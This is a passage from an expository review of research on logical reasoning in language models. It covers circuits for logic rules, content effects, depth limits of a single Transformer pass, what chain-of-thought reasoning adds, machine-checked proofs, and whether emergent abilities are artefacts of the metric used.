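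A preference for "A" over "D" mainly shows that the model has found the right rule, so Hong and colleagues ran a separate test in which they swapped the truth values in the facts. The fact-processing heads had the strongest effect. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, they also changed "or" to "and" and found heads that attend to these words and strongly influence the answer. This may be the closest anyone has come to locating a logical operator in such a model.

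They describe the models as lazy because little seemed to happen before the question appeared. This seems to conflict with the early processing of facts that Chen and colleagues report, but the two experiments vary different things. Changing a fact can reveal work done before the question, but changing only the question cannot, because all the text before it stays the same.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a circuit for syllogisms that looks less like the use of a rule. GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights, was given prompts of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The intended answer is C. The main competitor is B, which followed "A are" earlier in the prompt, and some early attention heads push the model toward repeating it. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, and a head in layer 11 then lowers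 the probability of B. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. Kim and colleagues call this error correction and conclude that it does not involve "generalizable and abstract logical primitives".

Suppressing the repeated term gives the right answer here, but it would also give C after "All A are B. All C are B", from which "all A are C" doesn't follow. For example, all cats are animals and all dogs are animals, but cats aren't dogs. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit only on valid forms, so we don't know whether GPT-2 makes this mistake. They also scored "all A are B" as an error, even though it follows from the premises because it is the first one. Their task therefore measures whether the model reaches the new conclusion, which is narrower than measuring whether its answer is valid.

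### Variables in place of words

To apply a rule of logic regardless of content, a model needs a way to represent a placeholder that can stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a representation in Llama3-70B. They had the model continue a pattern, either ABA or ABB. For example, after "fox jar fox" and "pen sky pen", it should continue "cup mud" with "cup". The tokens were random, so the model could not rely on familiar associations, and it got 95 percent right.

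They describe three stages.

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. They mark the last token as an A if it matches the first, or as a B if it matches the second.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of these variables, predicting that an A comes next. They are largely separate from ordinary induction heads, which continue repeated sequences of actual tokens.
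3. In late layers, retrieval heads fetch the token that A stands for in the unfinished example, which is "cup".

One test separated a token from its role by comparing prompts containing "fox jar fox" with prompts containing "jar fox fox". The last "fox" plays A in the first pattern (ABA) and B in the second (ABB). Copying the activations of the abstraction heads at that token from one prompt to the other moved the answer toward what the other pattern required, so these heads carried the role. Removing the most influential heads of any one stage quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, while nearly all of the least influential heads in the same layers could be removed before that happened. Each of these tests used only 20 prompts, and the copying test used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

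The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still carried some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why the subject matter of an argument affects a model's reasoning. Continuing an ABA pattern also isn't a logical inference, because it only requires comparing tokens and doesn't involve "if" or "not".

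In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied when such variables develop. They trained small Transformers from scratch on a similar task, then averaged the activations at the third token separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. In new prompts, they swapped one average for the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the model then gave the answer for the other pattern.

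The flip rate depended mostly on how varied the training data was. When the models first reached 95 percent accuracy, the flip rate was 0 with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5 percent with 100, and close to 100 percent with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised it from 5 to 95 percent. Small-vocabulary models could also reach a high flip rate if trained for much longer. A network without attention reached 100 percent too, so the Transformer's design is not essential. Of the three stages in Llama3-70B, only the abstraction heads appeared in the small Transformers, which applied the pattern to new tokens in another way.

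Li and Webb also trained models on data in which each token always played the same role. If "fox" is only ever an A, a model can recognise ABA by seeing "fox" in third place, without comparing tokens. These models had near-perfect scores on new prompts of the same kind, with a flip rate near zero. When the researchers reversed the roles, models with a 100-token vocabulary failed, but those with larger vocabularies still succeeded. If the same holds for language models, they should handle a form of argument most abstractly when it appears in their training text with many different contents.

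### When plausibility interferes with validity

Language models, like people, are biased toward judging arguments valid when the conclusions are believable, which psychologists call a content effect. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured this bias in ten open models, using syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions were true in the real world, such as "some dogs are canines", and half were false, such as "some dogs are cats". The models had to judge only whether each conclusion followed from the premises.

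The measure compares a model's accuracy when plausibility points to the right answer with its accuracy when plausibility points to the wrong one:

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{valid, plausible} - \text{valid, implausible}) + (\text{invalid, implausible} - \text{invalid, plausible})\big]$$

Each term is the accuracy on that kind of argument. The result is 1 if plausibility alone decides the answers and 0 if it has no net influence. These are the figures for four of the models when they answered immediately.

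| Model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0% | 28.7% | 80.8% | 93.1% | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% | 60.9% | 67.5% | 98.0% | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.3% | 60.9% | 90.8% | 97.1% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0% | 89.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% | 0.063 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap was 39.1 points on valid arguments and 30.5 points on invalid ones, for a mean of 34.8 points, or 0.348. Across the ten models, this mean ranged from 0.063 to 0.418. It ranged from −0.006 to 0.147 when the models reasoned in writing first.

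Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in the activations. At each layer, they averaged the activations just before the answer over all arguments the model called valid, and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The result is a direction, a common form of representation in these models. Adding it to the activations should make the model more likely to answer "valid". They computed another direction from a task in which the model judged single statements true or false.

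The two directions were similar, scoring between 0.48 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The validity direction scored between −0.17 and 0.13 when compared with directions from two unrelated tasks, judging whether a request is harmful and judging which of two categories is broader. Adding the "true" direction while the model judged an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the "valid" direction could change "false" to "true". In nine of the ten models, this kind of steering flipped more than 75 percent of the answers at one or more layers.

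One possible explanation, which has little to do with logic, is that activations near the end of the network may mostly carry the answer the model is about to give, and "valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers. In the dog-and-cat experiments by Thavarasa and Sukumar, patches in the late layers of one model did carry the answer word. The two control tasks don't rule this explanation out, because neither has an answer that means "yes" as clearly. Researchers could test it by having the model answer with neutral labels, such as X and Y, and swapping what the labels mean.

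Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with more similar directions also tended to show larger content effects. The method may produce part of this correlation, because the researchers grouped the arguments by the model's own answers. Their percentages imply that about two thirds of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those it called invalid. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore partly reflects plausibility, and more so in a model with a stronger bias. Written reasoning made the content effect much smaller but left the directions about as similar, so their similarity doesn't explain why written reasoning helps.

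To correct the bias, they subtracted the average activation during judgments of truth from the average during judgments of validity, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, so the correction mostly spread the errors more evenly. Random guessing would also give a content effect of about zero. For Qwen3-14B, they report that the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 percent. That would be a real improvement, but they also give 96.70 as this model's accuracy with written reasoning, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. They also chose the layer by its results, which favours the method.

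They suspect that the bias comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. A model would then seldom need to distinguish validity from truth. Something similar happened in Li and Webb's small models when each token always had the same role.

### From a circuit to a command of logic

The circuits are good evidence that these models do more than recall familiar sentences, but they don't show that the models have learned logic. One reason for doubt is that results vary widely across rules. Qwen3-14B got 100 percent of the De Morgan problems right whether the facts or the expression came first, but on problems built on "A and not-A" it got only 54.1 percent right with the facts first and 48.1 percent with the expression first. Anyone who understood "and" and "not" would find "A and not-A" easier, because the answer doesn't depend on the facts. Chen and colleagues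 report the same stages of processing for all 11 rules, so those stages are evidently not enough to get the answers right.

The circuit in GPT-2 Medium has a narrower range. The model reached 60 percent accuracy on only four of 15 valid forms of syllogism, and none of those four contains a negation. On "All C are B. No A are B. Therefore, no A are", it preferred the correct ending, C, to B only 4 percent of the time. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards. Qwen3-32B correctly judged 91 percent of the syllogisms in the content-effect study without written reasoning, but nobody has shown that it uses a larger version of the same circuit.

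A circuit with separate parts for different steps doesn't show that a model has mastered the task. Hong and colleagues trained three-layer Transformers only on their implication problems, and these models got nearly everything right with a mechanism that didn't separate the steps. The large models, whose circuits did separate them, produced correct proofs only 70 to 86 percent of the time.

Most of these analyses leave out the problems that models get wrong, which would be especially informative. If the same circuit is active during failures, the model may have the rule but misapply it. The model may have the rule only for some kinds of problem if other components are active instead. Hong and colleagues found that when models failed on "or" problems, the first word of the proof was already wrong. For example, a model would begin with "B" although A was the true fact. This suggests that the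 error was in selecting the fact, before the model had written any reasoning.

Results are mixed when the content of a problem changes. Llama3-70B handled random tokens well, and the GPT-2 circuit still worked when Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers or "all" with "each". It also worked with ordinary words when the premises were true. With false premises, such as "all people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but could no longer reproduce the model's performance alone. Other heads also contributed, apparently by supplying knowledge about the words. In the sentence about pilots that ends "Therefore, all pilots are", replacing "pilots" should not affect the choice between "people" and "blond". On average, such replacements considerably weakened the preference for the right answer in problems with real words but had almost no effect in problems with letters.

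A model must also recognise when a rule doesn't apply, but the circuit studies provide little evidence about this. Kim and colleagues used only valid argument forms, and every problem in Chen and colleagues' set has a definite answer. Hong and colleagues allowed the answer "undetermined", but they concentrated on the first word of the proof, before the model gives its answer. The content-effect study included arguments whose conclusions don't follow, and Qwen2.5-32B accepted about a third of them when the conclusion was plausible, compared with 2 percent when it was not.

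## What written reasoning steps add

Most of the models in these circuit studies had to answer immediately. Current models usually write a chain of thought first, producing intermediate steps token by token that they can read back. Writing out the reasoning greatly reduced the bias toward believable conclusions that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured. It should also help for a mathematical reason, because a model's layers limit how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it writes anything.

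### Why a single pass is shallow

A Transformer runs through its layers once to choose each token. Each layer updates the vectors of all the tokens at the same time, using only the output of the layer below. In a model with 32 layers, a result can therefore depend on at most 32 updates in sequence. A longer prompt gives each layer more vectors to update, but it doesn't add layers.

Computer scientists analyse such limits with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that Boolean circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input is, and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All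 except "not" can take any number of inputs. Even with their fixed depth, these circuits can solve problems such as multiplication, division and sorting, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025).

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a Transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that, for an input of $n$ tokens, the model stores each number with about $\log n$ bits of precision. Proofs of this kind build a small Boolean circuit for each operation in a layer and join the circuits together, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Each circuit has a fixed depth, so the combined circuit for a fixed number of layers does too. Transformers are practical to train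 at a large scale because they do so much in parallel, but Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any other design with that advantage will probably face a similar limit.

To prove that a problem is beyond a single pass, one must also prove that it lies outside TC⁰, which nobody has done for the problems discussed below. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most specialists believe that it doesn't.

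### A running product, one step at a time

Suppose the letters ABCDE stand in a row. Move $p$ shifts the first three letters one place to the right, with the third going to the front, and move $q$ does the same to the last three. Given a list of moves, the task is to name the final arrangement. For the list $p, q, p, q$, the arrangements are

$$\text{ABCDE}\xrightarrow{p}\text{CABDE}\xrightarrow{q}\text{CAEBD}\xrightarrow{p}\text{ECABD}\xrightarrow{q}\text{ECDAB}$$

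Mathematicians call the combined effect of several moves their product, so each arrangement records the product of the moves so far. The order matters, because $p$ then $q$ gives CAEBD but $q$ then $p$ gives EABCD. If it didn't matter, as when someone turns a dial back and forth, a model would only need to count the moves of each kind, which it can do in a single pass.

These two moves can produce 60 arrangements, and their products form the group A₅. Barrington proved in 1986 that computing products in groups like this one is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems solved by Boolean circuits whose depth may grow with $\log n$. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most specialists believe, no Transformer can do the task in a single pass for lists of every length.

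A model that writes down the arrangement after each move only has to find the latest arrangement and the next move in each pass, then apply that move. This lets a model with only a few layers apply 100 moves in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero, because a written arrangement such as CAEBD is just part of the input to the next pass, however much work went into it. The paper proves that $T$ written steps are enough to simulate any Boolean circuit with $T$ gates.

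How much a chain of reasoning steps adds depends on how fast its length grows with the length of the input. The table gives the main results for models with about $\log n$ bits of precision. The last two rows assume an idealised attention head that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
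| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A regular language is a set of sequences that a device with a fixed number of states can recognise in one reading. The letters task is one, with a state for each of the 60 arrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a chain of about $n$ tokens is enough for all such tasks.

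A majority vote over many short chains can correct random errors, but on some problems it can't replace the steps of one long chain. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) consider a network of nodes in two separate pieces, where the task is to say which of two nodes is in the same piece as a starting node. A single chain can solve this if its length grows as a power of the number of nodes. If the model instead takes a majority vote over many chains of fixed length, its accuracy stays close to 50 percent, even if the number of chains also grows as a power of the number of nodes. This result assumes that some problems solvable with very little memory lie outside TC⁰. A shallow Boolean circuit can run all the short chains side by side and count the votes with majority gates, so the whole procedure stays within TC⁰.

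### What extra layers can do

Additional layers also add depth, and for some tasks surprisingly few are enough. The product of two moves is itself a move, so a model can combine the moves in neighbouring pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 128 moves shrinks to one in seven rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough to recognise any regular language on inputs of length $n$. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 moves and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. (They give larger figures, 107 and 440,000, because they leave out the rounding.)

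A similar method checks whether two nodes in a network are connected. It starts with paths of one link, joins pairs of them into paths of up to two links, then four, and so on. With 32 layers, it can handle networks of 128 nodes. But it needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million for 128 nodes. It also uses some attention heads that can look ahead in the text, which ordinary language models don't have.

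Merrill and Sabharwal tested their predictions by training networks of 6 to 24 layers to compute products in the group A₅. They measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95 percent accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer network extended it by only about seven tokens. Depth is therefore far more useful than width on this task. Developers fix an ordinary model's number of layers when they build it, but the model can write more reasoning steps whenever a problem needs them.

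The limits of a single pass don't explain failures on very short problems. Qwen3-14B's trouble with "A and not-A", for example, can't come from a lack of layers.

### What happens when the chain is erased

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what a trained model can do without the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow Boolean circuit can reach:

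$$\text{ceiling}_n = \sup_{C}\ \Pr_{x}\big[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a random input of length $n$, and $y(x)$ is the right answer. $C$ ranges over all Boolean circuits, including ones that use random bits, with depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$ for some constants $d$ and $s$. The stated ceiling for long products in A₅ is practically 1/60, the same as guessing. That figure must depend on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because if they were equal, a shallow Boolean circuit could compute every product correctly.

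Three theorems rest on the fact that running a model a fixed number of times is still a shallow computation. Under the necessity theorem, a model can't beat the ceiling if its chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain, such as a row of dots or a repeat of the question. Under the depth theorem, if a shallow procedure imitates the model's chains, the model can beat the ceiling by at most the difference between the imitations and the real chains, measured as a difference in probability. A model that does much better than the ceiling must therefore write steps that build on one another. Under the locality theorem, a shallow Boolean circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished chain, because the model does this in one final pass. None of the theorems requires the chain to be readable or to describe accurately how the model reached its answer.

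He and colleagues then trained small Transformers, most of them with four layers, to compute products in several groups. Models that wrote the running product after every move were perfectly accurate at every length up to 128. On A₅, replacing these written products with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Models trained without writing them kept track of about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, even though they received the correct running product at every position during training.

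Some of the other results don't follow from the theorems. Models that wrote down only every $k$-th product stayed at chance. A four-layer network can easily multiply a few moves at a time, so training evidently failed to find a method that exists. In another group, Z₆₀, the order of the moves doesn't matter, as with turns of a dial with 60 positions. The ceiling there is 1, and models trained without a chain solved the task completely. But models trained with a chain still fell to chance when He and colleagues erased it. A large drop may therefore occur because the model has learned to rely on its chain, even if the task doesn't require one.

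The same caution applies to their results on ordinary mathematics. They tested four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and on AIME, an American competition for high-school students. After each model finished reasoning, they replaced the reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME.

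He and colleagues interpret the loss as the share of problems that need the chain. However, their theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish which problems on a fixed list need one. A Boolean circuit of small fixed depth could store the answers to all 500. The models may also do badly because they have had little practice at answering after filler. The experiment therefore shows how much these models depend on their chains, but not how well a different model could do without one. For example, Qwen3-32B got 62 percent of four-move products in A₅ right with its chain and at most 3 percent without. A two-layer network can learn to follow eight moves, so a lack of depth can't explain why a far deeper one failed at four.

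Other edits to the chain suggest that, in the last pass, the model mostly picks out an answer it has already stated. When the researchers kept the first quarter, half or three quarters of Qwen3-32B's chain on the 2024 AIME, its accuracy was 13, 33 and 60 percent. The answer already appeared in the part they kept for 16, 38 and 68 percent of the problems. The order of the steps matters while the model is writing them, but shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens did as much damage as erasing everything.

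### Training on longer proofs

Training may not find a method that a network could carry out, as happened with BERT on SimpleLogic. Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary training does lead a simplified one-layer Transformer to track a running product in writing, including products that lie outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. How far the learned method extends depends on what the chain records. If the chain records the whole arrangement in the letters task, only one move leads from any given arrangement to any other, and the method carries over to much longer lists. If the chain records only the position of the letter A, many different moves have the same effect, the model's attention spreads to irrelevant ones, and the method extends only to some fixed multiple of the training length. Further training on chains the model wrote itself can double the length it handles at each stage.

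In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same issue in a real language model, Qwen3-4B. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm makes rewarded kinds of response more likely. Each problem gives facts and rules containing made-up words, followed by four candidate conclusions. All four have a proof tree of the same depth, but the generating program has removed or negated one axiom in three of them, so only one conclusion follows. The trees look alike and each conclusion has only one derivation, which should make statistical cues much less useful than they were in SimpleLogic. The reward is 1 for choosing the right conclusion and 0 otherwise.

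They measured $T$, the number of training steps the model needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on new problems, for different proof depths $D$. The results closely fitted

$$T = a\,D^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ was 1.05 when the rules used only "if-then", 1.67 with "and" added, and 1.77 with "not" as well. It reached 2.60 in the richest logic, which also had "or" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as many training steps in the simplest logic and six times as many in the richest. In the logic with "and", the exponent was 1.33 when the problems grew gradually deeper during training and 2.36 when the model saw only the deepest ones. These figures count training steps, which can involve very different amounts of text, so computation may grow at a different rate.

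Wang and colleagues conclude that language models' weakness in long reasoning isn't fundamental to the Transformer. Their models write out a chain of steps, so this conclusion is consistent with the limits on a single pass. But it goes further than the data, which cover a limited range of depths and models of up to 8 billion weights. In the richest logic, the models trained to depths of 12 and 14 fell to random guessing at about three times those depths. Even a model that had learned the rules could decline this way as its errors accumulated, especially since a deeper tree can have many more branches.

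The training also helped with problems that didn't involve made-up words. Average accuracy on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 49.4 to 60.1 percent after training on the richest logic, while training on the two simplest logics levelled off at around 52 percent. Rewards that ignored whether the answer was correct didn't produce the same gains. The model may have become better at applying rules whatever their content, or it may have benefited from a general habit of working at greater length, which it did develop during training. Either way, the improvement came from rewards for correct answers, so it isn't evidence that a model can learn this much logic from predicting text.

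### Proofs that a machine has checked

Rewarding a model for the right answer doesn't establish that its reasoning was valid. Formal proofs provide a stricter test. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which a program checks every step. The check depends only on the form of the statements, so a plausible conclusion can't make up for an invalid step, even in a long proof.

In July 2025, the best evidence still depended on human graders. An unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former winners of the competition graded the proofs.

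The largest collection so far appeared on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and include claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. The error rate is still unknown because specialists have had almost no time to read the other manuscripts.

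Some of the results have a Lean version, which means a computer has checked that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. The others have no such guarantee, and OpenAI warns that they may contain errors. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to release the work, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. Even for a formal proof, a person must confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Mathematicians must also judge whether the result is new or important.

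The formal proof may look nothing like the reasoning that led to it. For the ten earlier results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI said that the model first found the arguments, people then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean versions last. Putting a known argument into Lean is itself a difficult skill. The public benchmark run by Lean prefers problems that already have a published informal solution. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI has released only abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for the October results, and only for ten of the 372 families.

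A checked proof is also weak evidence of how reliably the model reasons. Suppose a model gets each step of a 500-step proof right 99 percent of the time. Without a checker, fewer than 1 percent of its attempts at the proof would be free of mistakes. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately and the model tries again, it will finish after about 505 steps on average. The final proof would look the same in both cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing Scientific American, that nearly all the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. But the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, so the agent could have discarded many steps along the way.

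These proofs are still much stronger evidence than a good score on short logic problems. The model may use familiar wording and statistical cues to choose what to try next, but these can't make an invalid step pass the checker. If the results are as new as OpenAI claims, the model can't have copied the proofs from its training text. To find out how often its reasoning goes wrong, researchers would need to see its unsuccessful attempts at the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it.

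## Abrupt gains with scale and the choice of metric

The claim that abilities appear abruptly comes from comparing models of different sizes. In the early 2020s, loss fell smoothly as models grew, but scores on some tasks did not improve as steadily. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these cases. An ability is emergent in the paper's sense if scores stay near the level of random guessing as scale increases and then rise well above it.

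### The first reports of emergence

Many of the cases come from BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks from 450 contributors, introduced in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022). Two members of Wei's team classified the tasks by hand, labeling 67 as emergent. OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA was the first model to do clearly better than guessing on 25 of these, and PaLM, a later Google model, was the first on the other 42. The table gives five examples from BIG-bench and other tests, each with the next smaller model that Wei and colleagues list for the same family.

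| Task | First model above guessing | Next smaller model | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion weights | 6.7 billion | 2 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 13 billion | 13 |
| MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 7.1 billion | 10 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher, 280 billion | 7.1 billion | 39 |
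| Word in Context, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 62 billion | 9 |

The scores jump partly because the tested model sizes are far apart. Gopher's rise on TruthfulQA depends on one model that is 39 times as large as the next largest, so the data fit either a sudden leap anywhere in that gap or a steady climb across it. The lists of model sizes contain three for PaLM, four each for Gopher and Chinchilla, eight for GPT-3 and 13 for LaMDA. Each size is also usually a single training run, and runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different abilities.

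The size at which an ability appears varies between models. LaMDA needed 68 billion weights to do arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA scored close to chance with more than twice as many. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason. At first, training on written instructions seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion weights, but other researchers soon got similar results with 11 billion.

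Researchers disagreed about which tasks improve abruptly. *Beyond the Imitation Game* reports that tasks that improve gradually tend to rely on knowledge or memorisation, while those with a sudden "breakthrough" often involve several steps or brittle metrics. The paper's abstract on Google's research site mentions a reasoning or algorithmic component instead of brittle metrics. But when Wei and colleagues grouped the tasks by keyword, they found no clear pattern. Analogies and word meanings had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks, logical reasoning had an unremarkable share, and arithmetic had a relatively low one. One logic task, on deducing the order of objects, was emergent, but every model they examined performed at chance level on another, on formal fallacies and syllogisms.

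### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the way researchers score answers can create abrupt gains. Errors compound over the tokens of an answer. If all ten tokens of an answer must be right and errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability $p$ scores $p^{10}$.

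| Probability of getting each token right | Average number right out of 10 | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model's per-token accuracy on ten-token answers rises from 0.5 to 0.7, it gets an average of two more tokens right per answer, but its exact-match score barely changes. The same increase in per-token accuracy, from 0.7 to 0.9, raises the score by 32 percentage points.

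To connect this with scaling laws, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token, $\ell$, falls as a power of the number of weights $N$. If the loss uses natural logarithms, $p = e^{-\ell}$, so the score on answers of $k$ tokens is

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{k} = e^{-k\,\ell(N)}, \qquad \ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. Halving the loss replaces the score with its square root. Starting from 0.1 percent, four successive halvings take it to about 3, 18, 42 and 65 percent. Each halving requires the same proportional increase in size, so on the usual logarithmic axis the score looks flat at first and then shoots up, although the loss has followed one simple law throughout.

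Small tests make the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 90 percent of the time, so a reader of the graph will conclude that it can't do the task at all.

The calculation works well on a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores for three-digit addition from a survey by Berti and colleagues: 1 percent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 percent with 13 billion, and 80 percent with 175 billion. If every answer has three digits and the errors are independent, these scores correspond to 22, 43 and 93 percent accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit therefore rose by about 19 points per doubling of size between the first two models and by 13 between the last two. Accuracy on whole answers sped up instead, rising by about 6 points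 per doubling and then by 19.

### Tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on long answers jumped abruptly as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement became gradual. By generating more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length.

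Schaeffer and colleagues had only four model sizes to test, however, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Four points are too few to establish whether a curve is smooth or jumps. Errors on neighbouring digits also aren't independent, as they acknowledge, because a forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. The experiment does show that these arithmetic scores can be explained without a sudden change in the model.

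They next surveyed BIG-bench, using a score that its creators had devised for detecting jumps. For models in order of size, with scores $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, its magnitude is

$$\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a negative sign if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best one. If the scores are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 60, the range is 50 and the typical step is 1, which gives 50. If they climb from 10 to 60 in four equal steps, the result is only 4. By this measure, at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a separate list of cases labelled by hand, more than 92 percent involved just two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. That percentage would be more persuasive beside the share of all BIG-bench results that use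 these two metrics, since two very common metrics would account for most of the jumps even if the choice of metric made no difference.

Because LaMDA's outputs were public, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" could rescore them on multiple-choice tasks where the model had shown a jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

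Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. In one family of networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when the network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not whether one did so in a particular language model.

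Schaeffer put the conclusion more strongly in interviews than the paper does. He told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", whereas the paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities and that its argument covers only some of the earlier claims.

### Jumps that the metric doesn't explain

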